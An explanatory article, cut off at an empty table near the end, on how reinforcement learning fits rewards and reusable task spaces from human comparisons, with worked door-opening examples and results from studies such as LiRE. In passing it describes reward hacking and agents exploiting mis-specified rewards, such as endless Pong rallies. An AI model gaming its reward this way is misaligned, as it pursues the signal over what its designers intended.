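# Learning reusable task spaces from human comparisons in reinforcement learning

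## Rewards, comparisons and spaces of tasks

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical signal, the reward. In a board game, the rules determine what earns reward, but specifying this for a household robot is often very hard. Much research therefore replaces the hand-written reward with people's answers to simple questions, such as which of two short videos shows the better behaviour. Most of this research turns the answers into a reward for one task. A smaller line of work uses them to build or search a space in which each point stands for a different task. Answers collected once can then serve many tasks, or a few answers can pick out the right task from a space that the agent learned earlier without any reward.

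### States, actions, policies and returns

In one set-up from *Weakly-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Controllable Behavior* (2020), a robot arm faces a door. The *state* is everything about the scene that affects what happens next, here the angles of the arm's joints and of the door. The agent often gets only an *observation* of the state, in this case a camera image of 48 by 48 pixels. An *action* is a command to the motors. The *policy*, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. Running the policy produces a *trajectory* of states and actions, and a *segment* is a short stretch of a trajectory.

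A *reward function* $r(s,a)$ attaches a number to each state and action. Suppose the robot earns 1 at every time step at which the door stands open by at least 30 degrees, and 0 at every other step. In a segment of four steps with the door at 10, 35, 50 and 60 degrees, the rewards are 0, 1, 1 and 1, and their sum, the *return*, is 3. In a slower segment with the door at 10, 20, 35 and 45 degrees the return is 2. Over long runs researchers usually count later rewards for less, by means of a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

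$$\text{return} = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the two segments have returns of about 2.44 and 1.54. The agent tries to find the policy with the highest expected return. Many algorithms search for this policy using the *action-value function* $Q^\pi(s,a)$, the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following $\pi$.

The one-line 30-degree rule is a poor reward. A robot that tears the handle off while opening the door scores as well as a careful one, and a robot that never opens the door past 29 degrees has no signal to learn from. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual fix for the missing signal, which is to replace the all-or-nothing reward with the negative distance to the goal. It also gives a typical hand-made reward for a simulated walking figure, which adds up terms for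 staying upright, moving forward and not wasting effort. The designer has to balance these terms. If the balance is wrong, the agent may collect plenty of reward without doing what the designer intended, a failure known as reward hacking.

People can often judge a behaviour even when they cannot perform it or write a formula for it. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) compares them to sports coaches, who can give useful feedback to athletes they could never match.

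### From two returns to a probability

To learn from a comparison, an algorithm needs some assumption about how a person's choice depends on the reward. Nearly all of the work uses the model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking by paired comparisons. Write $R_A$ and $R_B$ for the summed rewards of segments $A$ and $B$. Then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}$$

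where $A \succ B$ means that the person prefers $A$. For the two door segments, with returns of 3 and 2, this gives $e^3/(e^3+e^2) = 1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$. The model predicts that the person picks the faster opening about 73 times in 100.

The probability depends only on the difference between the returns. Returns of 103 and 102 give the same 0.73, so comparisons leave the zero point of the reward undetermined, among other things. Some versions divide the returns by a temperature $\tau$, which sets how sharply choices follow the reward. For the same two segments, $\tau = 0.5$ gives 0.88 and $\tau = 10$ gives 0.52, which is close to chance.

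Yu and colleagues list evidence that people do not always choose as this convenient formula predicts. For example, suppose the door stays shut in two clips, but in one the gripper moves steadily towards the handle. Both clips have a return of 0, so the model predicts an even split, but almost anyone would prefer the clip with the moving gripper. One alternative scores a segment by its regret, which is how much worse each action was than the best action available at that moment, and so gives credit for moving towards the handle. Other variants weight some moments of the clip more than others, or extend the formula from pairs to whole rankings.

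### The standard method

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought comparisons into reinforcement learning with large neural networks. Earlier researchers had also learned from preferences, but mostly on small problems or with hand-written features. The method uses two networks, a policy and a *reward model* that predicts the reward of each observation and action, and repeats three steps.

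1. **Compare segments.** The policy acts, and a person sees two clips of the result, each one to two seconds long. The person marks one as better, calls them equal, or declares them impossible to compare, in which case the pair drops out.
2. **Fit a reward model.** The algorithm adjusts the reward model so that the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to predicted rewards, agrees with the answers. The measure of disagreement is the cross-entropy loss, $-\log P$ of the answer that the person gave. If the predicted returns are 3 and 2 and the person chose the first segment, the loss is $-\log 0.73 \approx 0.31$; had the person chosen the second, it would be 1.31, and the network would have to change more.
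3. **Train the policy.** An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm maximises the predicted reward. The new behaviour supplies new clips for the next round of comparisons.

Christiano and colleagues adjusted the second step by assuming that a tenth of all answers are random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious. The prediction for the door segments then falls from 0.73 to 0.71, and no prediction can rise above 0.95, which keeps a single careless answer from changing the reward model too much.

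Their results explain why the method spread. With 700 comparisons from people, the agent did nearly as well on eight simulated robot tasks as it did with the true reward. On seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons, it learned a good deal on most and equalled ordinary reinforcement learning on some, though it never got past the first level of Q*bert. A one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips, for which nobody had a reward function, from 900 comparisons in under an hour. Each curve for human feedback comes from a single run, so small differences between curves mean little. For repeated runs the researchers used a *scripted teacher*, a program that answers from the known reward in place of a person. People were usually somewhat less efficient than the program, but they did better on a four-legged robot, apparently because they were told to favour clips in which it stood upright.

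Evidence also supported the choice of comparisons over scores. People found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. Even when a program supplied perfect scores, fitting comparisons worked much better than fitting scores on the robot tasks, though neither was consistently better on Atari.

The timing of the comparisons also mattered. When the researchers collected them all at the start and then froze the reward model, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. The reward model had learned only part of the game from the early clips, and the policy then reached situations those clips did not cover.

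The same scheme now has several forms. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes it for language models, where the segments are answers to a prompt. In robotics, *SENIOR* (2025) applies it to six simulated and four real manipulation tasks, and changes which clips people see and how the robot explores. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage version for agents that may learn only from a fixed set of recordings. It fits the reward model to the few labelled segments and uses it to assign rewards to the rest, then trains a policy on the result.

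### Spaces of tasks

The 900 comparisons that produced the backflip are useful only for backflips. The researchers collected 800 more to train another simulated robot to walk forward on one leg. Each comparison carries at most one bit of information, and Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) estimate in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* that a person provides a few hundred bits per hour. A user who wants a door open, then shut, then halfway open would need a separate set of comparisons for each task, even though all three concern the same door angle.

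A *task space* is a set of vectors $z$, each standing for a task, together with a policy $\pi_z$ that takes the vector as an extra input. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) treats the vector as the output of an encoder, a network that turns a reward function into a short list of numbers. A good encoder has to keep everything about the reward that affects behaviour, and to place similar tasks near one another so that the policy also works on vectors it was not trained on. These two requirements conflict. Also, since different reward functions can lead to the same behaviour, a task may not have one right vector.

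The simplest task space is a **space of goals**. Each vector is a state to reach, such as the door open at 60 degrees, and the policy $\pi(a \mid s, g)$ receives the current state $s$ and the goal $g$. Goals are easy to explain and check. They don't specify how to reach the state, so a goal space can't represent "open the door without letting it bang" unless the state also records speed or noise.

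A **space of weights on features** covers tasks of that sort. Here each step has a list of measured properties $\phi$, and a task is a list of weights $w$ that turns them into a reward:

$$r = \phi \cdot w = \phi_1 w_1 + \phi_2 w_2 + \dots$$

Suppose the features are the number of degrees by which the door opened and the effort of the motors. A step that opens the door by 5 degrees with effort 2 earns $5 - 1 = 4$ under the weights $(1, -0.5)$, which reward opening the door with little effort. The same step earns $-6$ under $(-1, -0.5)$, which reward closing it with little effort. An agent that has recorded a policy's expected feature totals, called its *successor features*, can compute the policy's value on each task with one dot product and no new trials. If a policy opens the door by 60 degrees in total with total effort 30, its value, ignoring discounting, is 45 on the first task and $-75$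 on the second. However, every task must be a weighted sum of the listed features. If no feature records scratches on the handle, no weights can express the task of avoiding them.

In a **space of vectors that condition a policy**, the coordinates need not have any meaning that a person could name. A vector $z$ is defined by what the robot does when the policy receives it. For example, one vector may produce a slow pull on the handle, and a neighbouring vector a faster pull. Forward-backward representations, which are pairs of encoders learned from recordings without rewards, provide such a space. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) describes them as a family of policies $\pi_z$, with one policy for every vector. The space can include tasks that nobody thought to list, but the user must still find the right vector, and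 comparisons are one way to search for it.

The forms overlap, since a policy can take a goal or a list of weights as its input just as well.

### What "reward-free" means

Papers in this area use "reward-free" in at least three senses, and a method can be reward-free in one sense but not another.

"Reward-free" can describe a dataset that contains no rewards. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from a dataset of states, actions and next states, and the reward function is specified only when a task is given. An algorithm may still generate its own rewards while training on such data. Di Ventura and colleagues reserve "reward-free" for methods whose training objective contains no reward and call the others "pseudo reward-free". They classify forward-backward representations as pseudo reward-free because training them requires sampled task vectors, each of which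 represents some reward.

**Learning without a reward model.** Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, call a method reward-free if it trains the policy on comparisons directly and skips the separate reward network. Their main case is direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method for language models. The reward is still there in the algebra. Up to a term that depends only on the prompt $x$, the reward of an answer $y$ is

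$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training and $\beta$ a constant. Nor does leaving out the network remove the errors of a badly fitted reward. Xu and colleagues construct a case with three possible answers and a single comparison, between the first two. DPO can fit that comparison perfectly and still give a probability of 0.9 to the third answer, which nobody had judged and which the original model never produced. *Inverse Preference Learning* (2023) does something similar for robots: it trains only an action-value function, from which reward values follow by calculation. The method of Yang and colleagues searches for a task vector without fitting a reward model, but its derivation assumes a reward that is linear in the features of an encoder.

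Supervision can be independent of any one task's reward. The answer to "In which image is the door opened wider?" is equally useful for a robot that should open the door and for one that should shut it, whereas "Which clip do you prefer?" already assumes a task. This kind of independence from reward matters most for building a reusable space, but it does not specify how the agent trains afterwards.

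Many methods that carry the label, in whichever sense, do compute a reward internally. *Weakly-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Controllable Behavior* is a clear case. During training the agent gets no rewards from outside, only answers to questions like the one about the door. From these it learns an encoder $e$, and it then rewards itself with the negative squared distance to a goal $z_g$ in the encoder's space:

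$$r_t = -\lVert e(s_{t+1}) - z_g \rVert^2$$

If the goal has a door coordinate of 0.5, a state at 0.2 earns $-0.09$ and a state at 0.4 earns $-0.01$. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then maximises the sum of these rewards. Although nobody wrote this reward by hand, it can still be wrong. If the door coordinate also rises slightly with the brightness of the room, a robot in strong light would stop short of the goal angle and still receive the full reward.

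## Deciding whether one reward function is enough and what to ask

The choice between one reward and a space of tasks depends partly on how much comparisons reveal about even a single reward. An answer to "Which clip is better?" usually carries much less than its limit of one bit. If a person picks the better of the two door clips 73 times in 100, as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts for returns of 3 and 2, one answer carries only about 0.16 bits about which clip has the higher return. The answer also doesn't show how much better the preferred clip is, so someone who prefers a door at 60 degrees to one at 59 gives the same answer as someone who prefers 60 degrees to 10.

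The answer also doesn't show which moment in a clip mattered. *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) estimates a return for each clip from the comparisons and divides it equally among the clip's steps. A decision tree then sorts the steps into groups by simple rules, and the reward for a group is the average share of its steps. Suppose one rule separates steps where the door is open by at least 30 degrees, whose true reward is 1, from the others, whose true reward is 0. Two clips of four steps each, with three and two steps past 30 degrees, have estimated returns of 3 and 2, so their steps get shares of 0.75 and 0.5. The steps past 30 degrees then average 0.65 and the others 0.58. Adding a third four-step clip, in which the door stays shut and the return is 0, lowers the average for the others to 0.25. So the method can separate good moments from bad ones only if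 the clips contain them in different proportions.

Researchers accept these losses because people compare more consistently than they score. Bewley and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the scale that people must keep in mind when scoring, which can drift over time.

### Shifts, scale and noise

Some gaps remain however many answers people give. The undetermined zero point is one of them. In two segments of $L$ steps each, a constant $c$ added to the reward of every step cancels out:

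$$(R_A + cL) - (R_B + cL) = R_A - R_B$$

The shift is harmless if every run has the same length, but it can be disastrous if the agent's actions decide when a run ends, as Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) point out in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. For example, if an agent on a grid loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, its best policy is to get there quickly. If 2 points are added to every step, the agent earns 1 point per step until it reaches the goal, so its best policy is never to get there. Comparisons between segments of equal length fit both rewards equally well. Knox and colleagues suspect this is one reason researchers so often force all runs to the same length. In their own grid experiments, where runs could end early, the usual method failed badly without a workaround.

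Scale has a similar problem, because larger rewards with more noise can predict the same choices. Returns of 3 and 2 at a temperature of 1 give a 0.73 probability of choosing the higher return, and so do returns of 6 and 4 at a temperature of 2. Choosing it 73 times in 100 could therefore come from a person judging a small difference carefully or a large one carelessly. This hardly matters for one person and one task, since doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. But when an algorithm fits separate rewards to several people, a careful person's reward comes out larger than a careless person's, even if both want the same thing.

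### What unlimited comparisons could identify

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out what would remain unknown about the reward after infinitely many answers. They group all the rewards that would produce the same data. The data are good enough for a purpose, such as finding the best policy, if every reward in the group serves it equally well.

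In the most favourable case, people can compare segments of any length, and they make mistakes exactly as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts at a known temperature. Their answers then determine the reward of every transition that can occur, including where zero lies on the scale. For example, people could compare a one-step segment with an empty one, whose return is 0, although nobody asks for this comparison in practice. If they chose the single step 73 times in 100 at a temperature of 1, its reward would be about 1.

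Comparisons between complete runs leave more of the reward function undetermined. Suppose we add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state that has the same value at every starting state and is 0 at terminal states. Over a complete run, the added terms cancel except for one that is the same for all runs, so the change affects neither the comparisons nor the best policy.

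People who never made mistakes would reveal less about how much they value each outcome. In an example from Knox and colleagues, a safe action earns 0, while a risky one earns either a prize or $-10$ with equal chance. The agent should take the risk if the prize is 11, since it is then worth 0.5 on average, but not if the prize is 9, which makes it worth $-0.5$. A person who compares outcomes without error ranks the prize above safety and safety above the loss in both cases, so we can't tell from the answers whether the agent should take the risk. Mistakes would let us tell, because people make fewer of them when the difference in reward is large. But under the Bradley-Terry formula, a person would choose the safe outcome over the prize only about once in 60,000 times if the prize is 11, and once in 8,100 if it is 9. Telling these rates apart would take thousands of answers to a single question.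 Skalse and colleagues note that real datasets are finite and that people are unlikely to err exactly as the formula assumes.

Comparisons are still no worse in principle than the alternatives. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that, when rewards are weighted sums of features, comparisons between arbitrary trajectories rule out more reward functions than demonstrations or corrections do. This is because a comparison can involve any two trajectories, while a demonstration shows only that one trajectory is at least as good as others from the same starting state.

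### Tasks that no single reward expresses

All this assumes that a suitable reward exists. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that for some tasks no suitable Markov reward exists. A *Markov* reward depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. One example in the paper is the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is just the agent's position. Any of the four directions is acceptable, but no Markov reward ranks those four policies above all others.

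The reason is easier to see in a smaller case. A robot moves back and forth between two rooms and must switch on the lamp in exactly one of them, either one. The state records only which room the robot is in. Suppose "on in the first, off in the second" and "off in the first, on in the second" both earn the highest return. Then in each room "on" and "off" must be equally good, so switching on both lamps, or neither, also earns the highest return.

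A reward model trained on comparisons for this task must give "off" a higher reward than "on" in the second room to prefer one lamp to two, but it must do the opposite to prefer one lamp to none. The best fit is to predict 0.5 for every pair. Random answers would lead to the same predictions, so the predictions wouldn't reveal the conflict.

Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that either constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists, in time polynomial in the size of the problem. It requires a complete description of a finite environment, so it can't be used for a camera-guided robot arm. They drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting in small random environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the proportion of such sets grew as the policies within a set differed more from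 one another. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) addresses the same question for tasks with several objectives, tasks where risk matters and what it calls modal tasks, and derives conditions under which a Markov reward can express them.

One remedy is to add information to the state, such as the direction of the first move. The agent could then earn a reward of 1 for each move that repeats that direction. Another is to split the task into one task per direction, such as "always move left." Each of these four tasks is easy to reward, and a task vector could specify which one the policy should follow.

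Abel and colleagues also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments while no single reward works in all of them, even when the environments share the same states and actions. Such a task may have to be split, with different rewards for different environments. For example, a reward learned correctly in one kitchen may be wrong in another where the same movements have different effects.

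### Return or regret

A further difficulty is that people may judge clips by regret instead of return. When actions have predictable effects, Knox and colleagues define the regret of a segment $\sigma$ as

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \big(R_\sigma + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big)$$

where $R_\sigma$ is the segment's return and $V^*(s)$ is the highest return obtainable from state $s$. Regret is how much the segment cost compared with acting perfectly.

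In the grid with a reward of $-1$ per step, two clips start five steps from the goal. One shows two steps towards the goal and the other shows two steps away from it. Both have a return of $-2$, so the usual model predicts an even split in preferences. The first clip ends three steps from the goal, so its regret is $-5 - (-2 - 3) = 0$. The second ends seven steps away, so its regret is $-5 - (-2 - 7) = 4$. Applied to the difference in regret, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a probability of 0.98 that people prefer the first clip.

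When outcomes are random, Knox and colleagues measure regret by comparing each action with the best action, ignoring luck. In the prize example, people who judge this way prefer the risky action if the prize is 11 and the safe one if it is 9, whatever happened in the clip. Error-free answers based on regret therefore identify the best policy. Knox and colleagues prove that this holds generally, given unlimited comparisons.

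To find out which model fits people's preferences better, the researchers recruited subjects online for a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and the road surface, coins and roadblocks added or subtracted a dollar or two. The subjects first played the game to learn these values, then compared pairs of short clips. After removing people who misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 subjects. The average cross-entropy loss was 0.62 for return and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for guessing.

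The regret model predicts people's answers better than the return model, but neither predicts individual answers well. The regret model gave the answers people chose a geometric mean probability of about 0.57, compared with about 0.54 for the return model. With roughly 20 to 90 answers, rewards learned with the regret model led to near-optimal policies more often. With about 180 answers or more, rewards learned with either model always did.

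Other evidence suggests that return doesn't measure everything people care about. In a robotics test in *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared pairs of clips, with each clip's return displayed above it to help when they could not decide. In some pairs, most of them still preferred the clip with the lower return, because a clip with a high return can look clumsy or indirect.

The regret model assumes that people recognise the best action when they see it, which is doubtful in a task they barely know. Fitting it also takes a lot of computation, because calculating regret requires the value of the best policy for every reward function under consideration. Knox and colleagues approximate that value using the successor features of policies trained beforehand. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) attributes the return model's continued use to its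 simplicity and the amount of research built on it. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a compromise that accounts for what is likely to follow a clip without making all of the regret model's assumptions.

The dispute matters for reuse because regret depends on the best policy for a particular task, so the regret of every clip changes when the task changes. Questions about the door's angle avoid this problem.

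### Pooling answers from two tasks

Suppose each door-opening clip has two features, speed and quietness. Clip $A$ is fast and noisy, with totals $(2, 0)$. Clip $B$ is slow and quiet, with totals $(0, 2)$. By day the owner wants speed and prefers $A$; at night the owner wants quiet and prefers $B$. An algorithm receives equal numbers of both answers and fits one reward. If that reward predicts $A$ with probability $p$, the average loss per label is

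$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log p - \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-p)$$

The loss is lowest at $p = 0.5$, where it equals $\log 2 \approx 0.693$, the same as for guessing. Although the owner is perfectly consistent, the pooled answers do not determine whether speed is good or bad, because weights of $(1, 1)$, $(0, 0)$ and $(-5, -5)$ all give the two clips equal returns and fit equally well. With three daytime answers for every one at night, the best single prediction is 0.75, but the resulting agent still hurries at night.

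If each task has its own weights, $(1, 0)$ by day and $(0, 1)$ at night, the preferred clip in each task has a return of 2 and the other has a return of 0. The model then predicts the owner's choice with probability $1/(1+e^{-2}) \approx 0.88$, and the loss falls to 0.127 per label.

This works only if the algorithm knows, or can work out, which task each answer belongs to. If the hour is missing and the answers aren't grouped, the two sets of weights predict $A$ with probability $0.5 \times 0.88 + 0.5 \times 0.12 = 0.5$, and the loss is back to 0.693. Grouping helps even when the groups are unnamed. If the algorithm knows that two answers came from the same unknown hour, the loss drops to 0.46 per label, and with ten such answers it drops to 0.20, because the algorithm can infer the task from the first few. Models of disagreement between people rely on the same principle. To use the extra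 weights, the agent must also find out which task it faces when it acts.

### What to ask people

People can be asked questions other than "Which clip is better?", and these differ in what they identify and how much work they require.

| Question | Example | What the answers can identify | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | Which clip is better? | A reward for one task, apart from its zero point and scale | New answers for each new task |
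| Order on a named factor | In which image is the door open wider? | The order of scenes on that factor, for any task that uses it | Someone must list the factors, and each one needs its own answers |
| Similarity among three items | Is clip $A$ more like $B$ or $C$? | Which clips lie close together, with no names for the axes | Three clips to watch for at most one bit |
| Full ranking | Put these ten clips in order. | The order of every pair in the list | One long judgement, or a sequence of short ones |

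Questions about named factors use the same formula as preferences, with a factor's score in place of a return, so a task space built from the answers can also get the order right but the amounts wrong. For example, if a door is open 10, 20 and 60 degrees in three images, an encoder could place them at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 on its door coordinate and still order them correctly. A robot rewarded with the negative squared distance to 0.9 would then gain almost nothing by opening the door from 20 degrees to 60.

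Triplet questions, in which people judge similarity among three items, don't require a list of factors. They suit properties that people recognise but can't easily name, such as a hesitant way of reaching for a handle. However, the answers depend only on distances, which stay the same when a map is rotated or reflected. The angle of the door may therefore be spread across several coordinates, and the answers don't show which direction is better, so finding a particular task requires further information. The number of possible questions also grows quickly. Ten clips allow 360 triplet questions, compared with 45 pairs.

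People can also report how strong a preference is. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) studies six kinds of feedback, including ratings from 1 to 10. Yu and colleagues describe versions of the Bradley-Terry model that handle answers such as "slightly better" and "significantly better" by requiring a larger gap between the scores, or a more confident prediction, when the preference is strong. *ResponseRank* (2025) infers strength without an extra question, using people's response times to rank comparisons from strong preferences to weak ones. Response times can also reflect distraction or an awkward clip, so they are at best an indirect sign of strength.

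### Building a ranking from short answers

A ranking of $n$ items implies an order for $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, or 45 for ten items. The usual probability formula is the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices: the best item from the whole list, then the best of the remainder, and so on. For three clips with returns of 3, 2 and 0,

$$P = \frac{e^3}{e^3+e^2+e^0} \times \frac{e^2}{e^2+e^0} \approx 0.71 \times 0.88 \approx 0.62$$

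Many methods split a ranking into pairs and apply the Bradley-Terry formula to each, but the pairs are not independent evidence. A complete ranking of ten items produces 45 pairs but carries at most 22 bits of information, because ten items have only about 3.6 million possible orders.

A person can rank ten clips in at most 25 comparisons, instead of judging all 45 pairs, by inserting the clips one at a time into a ranked list. They compare each new clip with the middle clip in the list, then with the middle clip of the half where it belongs, and repeat until they find its place. A hundred clips have 4,950 pairs but take at most 573 comparisons. For $n$ clips, the number of comparisons grows roughly as $n \log n$.

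Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, applied this procedure to robot tasks in a method called LiRE. The person gives the usual answers, "better", "worse" or "equal", and equal clips share a place in the list. By default, LiRE starts a new list after every 100 answers. It trains an ordinary reward model on all the pairs that each list implies. In the experiments, each answer produced about 11 training pairs, but 500 answers covered only about 240 different clips, while 500 independent pairs would have covered up to 1,000.

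The hope was that a ranked list would show how much better one clip is than another. If a list places clip $c$ above $b$ and $b$ above $a$, a reward that fits all three pairs must have a bigger gap between $c$ and $a$ than between $c$ and $b$. Independent pairs rarely share clips, so they seldom allow this inference.

LiRE also replaced the exponentials in the Bradley-Terry formula with the returns themselves, kept positive:

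$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{R_A}{R_A + R_B}$$

Returns of 3 and 2 now give 0.6, as do 6 and 4, but 13 and 12 give 0.52. Doubling all rewards therefore doesn't change the result under this formula, but adding a constant does. The person's answers are the same under both formulas, so part of what a reward model appears to learn about zero points and amounts comes from the formula the researcher chose.

Choi and colleagues tested the method on recorded data from simulated robot tasks, with a scripted teacher. They made new datasets because on some popular ones an agent can do well with a completely wrong reward. With 500 answers, the success rates in percent were:

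| Task | Independent pairs | LiRE | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull a lever | 50.5 | 95.7 | 98.5 |
| Close a box | 10.3 | 51.5 | 93.4 |
| Press a button behind a wall | 0.1 | 79.1 | 56.3 |
| Sweep | 79.8 | 77.5 | 98.3 |

The comparison between ranked lists and independent pairs also changes the formula. On the box task, lists with the old formula reached 22.7 percent and independent pairs with the new formula reached 11.3 percent, so most of the gain came from combining lists with the new formula. On the lever task, the new formula alone reached 70.2 percent, compared with 57.9 percent for lists alone. Rankings clearly help, but the headline figures overstate how much they help on their own.

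The one test with human answers is encouraging but small. On a task of pressing a button from above, 200 answers led to 38 percent success with independent pairs and the old formula, 78 percent with lists and the old formula, and 91 percent with lists and the new formula. One of the paper's authors gave all the answers.

LiRE chooses each question based on the previous answer, so several people can't work on the same list at once. It also assumes that preferences are transitive, meaning that someone who prefers $A$ to $B$ and $B$ to $C$ also prefers $A$ to $C$. Pooling tasks can break this rule even when everyone answers carefully. If the clips rank $ABC$, $BCA$ and $CAB$ under three different tasks, then $A$ ranks above $B$ in two of the three tasks, $B$ above $C$ in two, and $C$ above $A$ in two. No single reward fits these majority preferences, and a clip's place in the list would depend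 on which questions came first. Choi and colleagues suggest building a separate list for each dimension of preference as future work.

Later work casts some doubt on whether longer lists are better. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) found that language models trained on rankings of four answers did not consistently outperform those trained on pairs, apparently because the reward model that ranked the answers made errors on the finer distinctions. A variant designed to tolerate such errors made better use of the longer lists. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) asks a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, to rank three to five images of a robot's progress in one query. Ranking more images this way doesn't require more queries, but the model still has to order them correctly.

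### A rule for choosing

The most direct way to test whether one reward function is enough is to show people the same pairs of clips under each task, and to repeat some pairs under the same task. The repeats are essential because they show how often answers disagree when the task hasn't changed. For example, if people pick the better clip 73 times in 100, two answers to the same question will disagree 39 percent of the time. If answers disagree more often between tasks than within them, that is evidence that the tasks need different rewards. If the two rates are about the same, one reward is enough.

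A single reward is also the better choice when:

- only one task matters and nobody expects to reuse the answers;
- there are too few answers to divide, since 100 answers split evenly among five tasks leave 20 for each;
- the state already contains whatever distinguishes the tasks, such as the time of day, so that one reward can depend on it;
- nobody can tell the agent which task it faces when it acts.

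The problem may be that the state leaves out some history, as in the task of always moving in the same direction. Adding that information to the state may be enough, so this is worth checking before dividing the data.

When only one reward is needed, it makes sense to ask people which behaviour they prefer overall. Inserting clips into a ranked list is a good way to collect these preferences if one person can answer in sequence. When several tasks share properties that people can name, such as the angle of a door, it is better to ask about those properties, because the answers remain useful when the task changes. Similarity questions make sense when people can see that behaviours differ but cannot name the difference, provided they can answer some further questions afterwards to identify the wanted task.

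## Building a task space from rankings on named factors

Image search used questions about named attributes before robotics did. *WhittleSearch* (2015) describes a search system that learns a separate ranking function for each attribute from people's comparisons of two images. People may have different internal scales for an attribute and still agree on which image has more of it. The system trains only on comparisons that most people agree on.

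*Weakly-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Controllable Behavior* uses this kind of question in reinforcement learning. Its method, weakly-supervised control, trains an encoder on the answers, then has the agent practise reaching goals in the encoder's space.

### From answers to an encoder

The user begins by listing $K$ factors, such as the angle of a door and the brightness of the room. For two images $s_1$ and $s_2$, the label for factor $k$ is

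$$y_k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f_k(s_1) < f_k(s_2) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $f_k(s)$ is the true value of the factor, which the algorithm does not receive. The label is 1 if the factor is smaller in image 1 than in image 2. If image 1 shows the door at 20 degrees in a bright room and image 2 shows it at 45 degrees in a dim one, the labels are $(1, 0)$. Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, call data of this kind *rank pairing*. The aim is a *disentangled* encoder, in which each coordinate follows one factor and nothing else.

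Weakly-supervised control uses the labels to train three networks, with a method adapted from Shu and colleagues. The simplest way to use the labels would be to fit one score per factor with the Bradley-Terry formula.

1. **The generator** turns a list of random numbers $z$, one per factor, into an image. Each number comes from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Two such lists give a pair of artificial images, and comparing the lists number by number gives the pair's labels.
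2. **The discriminator** scores a pair of images together with its labels. The score combines how realistic each image looks with how well the labels fit the order of the two images. Training adjusts the discriminator to tell real pairs from artificial ones, and adjusts the generator to make that harder. The generator can succeed only if a higher door number produces a wider door, because otherwise its labels would not fit its images.
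3. **The encoder** learns to recover $z$ from the generator's images. It trains only on artificial images, since those are the ones for which $z$ is known.

The objective printed in *Weakly-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Controllable Behavior* sets all the artificial labels to zero, but the theory of Shu and colleagues requires labels that come from comparing the two lists. If the objective were implemented as printed, the discriminator could recognise most real pairs by their labels alone, and nothing would make the door number correspond to the door.

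After this stage the researchers discard the generator and the discriminator. They keep the encoder and do not change it again.

### From the encoder to a policy

The user now selects the factors that matter for the intended tasks. The hardest pushing task has nine factors: the horizontal and vertical positions of the gripper and of three blocks, plus the lighting. Only the two coordinates of the blue block matter, so a goal is a pair of numbers.

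At the start of each episode, the agent sets a goal either by encoding an image from its own past experience or by sampling each coordinate uniformly between the smallest and largest values the encoder gives for the labelled images. The reward is the negative squared distance to the goal, measured only on the selected coordinates.

Suppose the encoded positions run from $-2$ to 2 in both directions and the agent draws the goal $(0.9, -0.2)$. Its first push brings the blue block to $(0.1, 0.1)$ and earns $-(0.8^2 + 0.3^2) = -0.73$. The next push brings the block to $(0.5, 0)$ and earns $-(0.4^2 + 0.2^2) = -0.20$, and then the episode ends. The block has missed its goal, but the agent can reuse the experience by pretending that it had a different one:

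| Goal | Reward for first push | Reward for second push |
|---|---|---|
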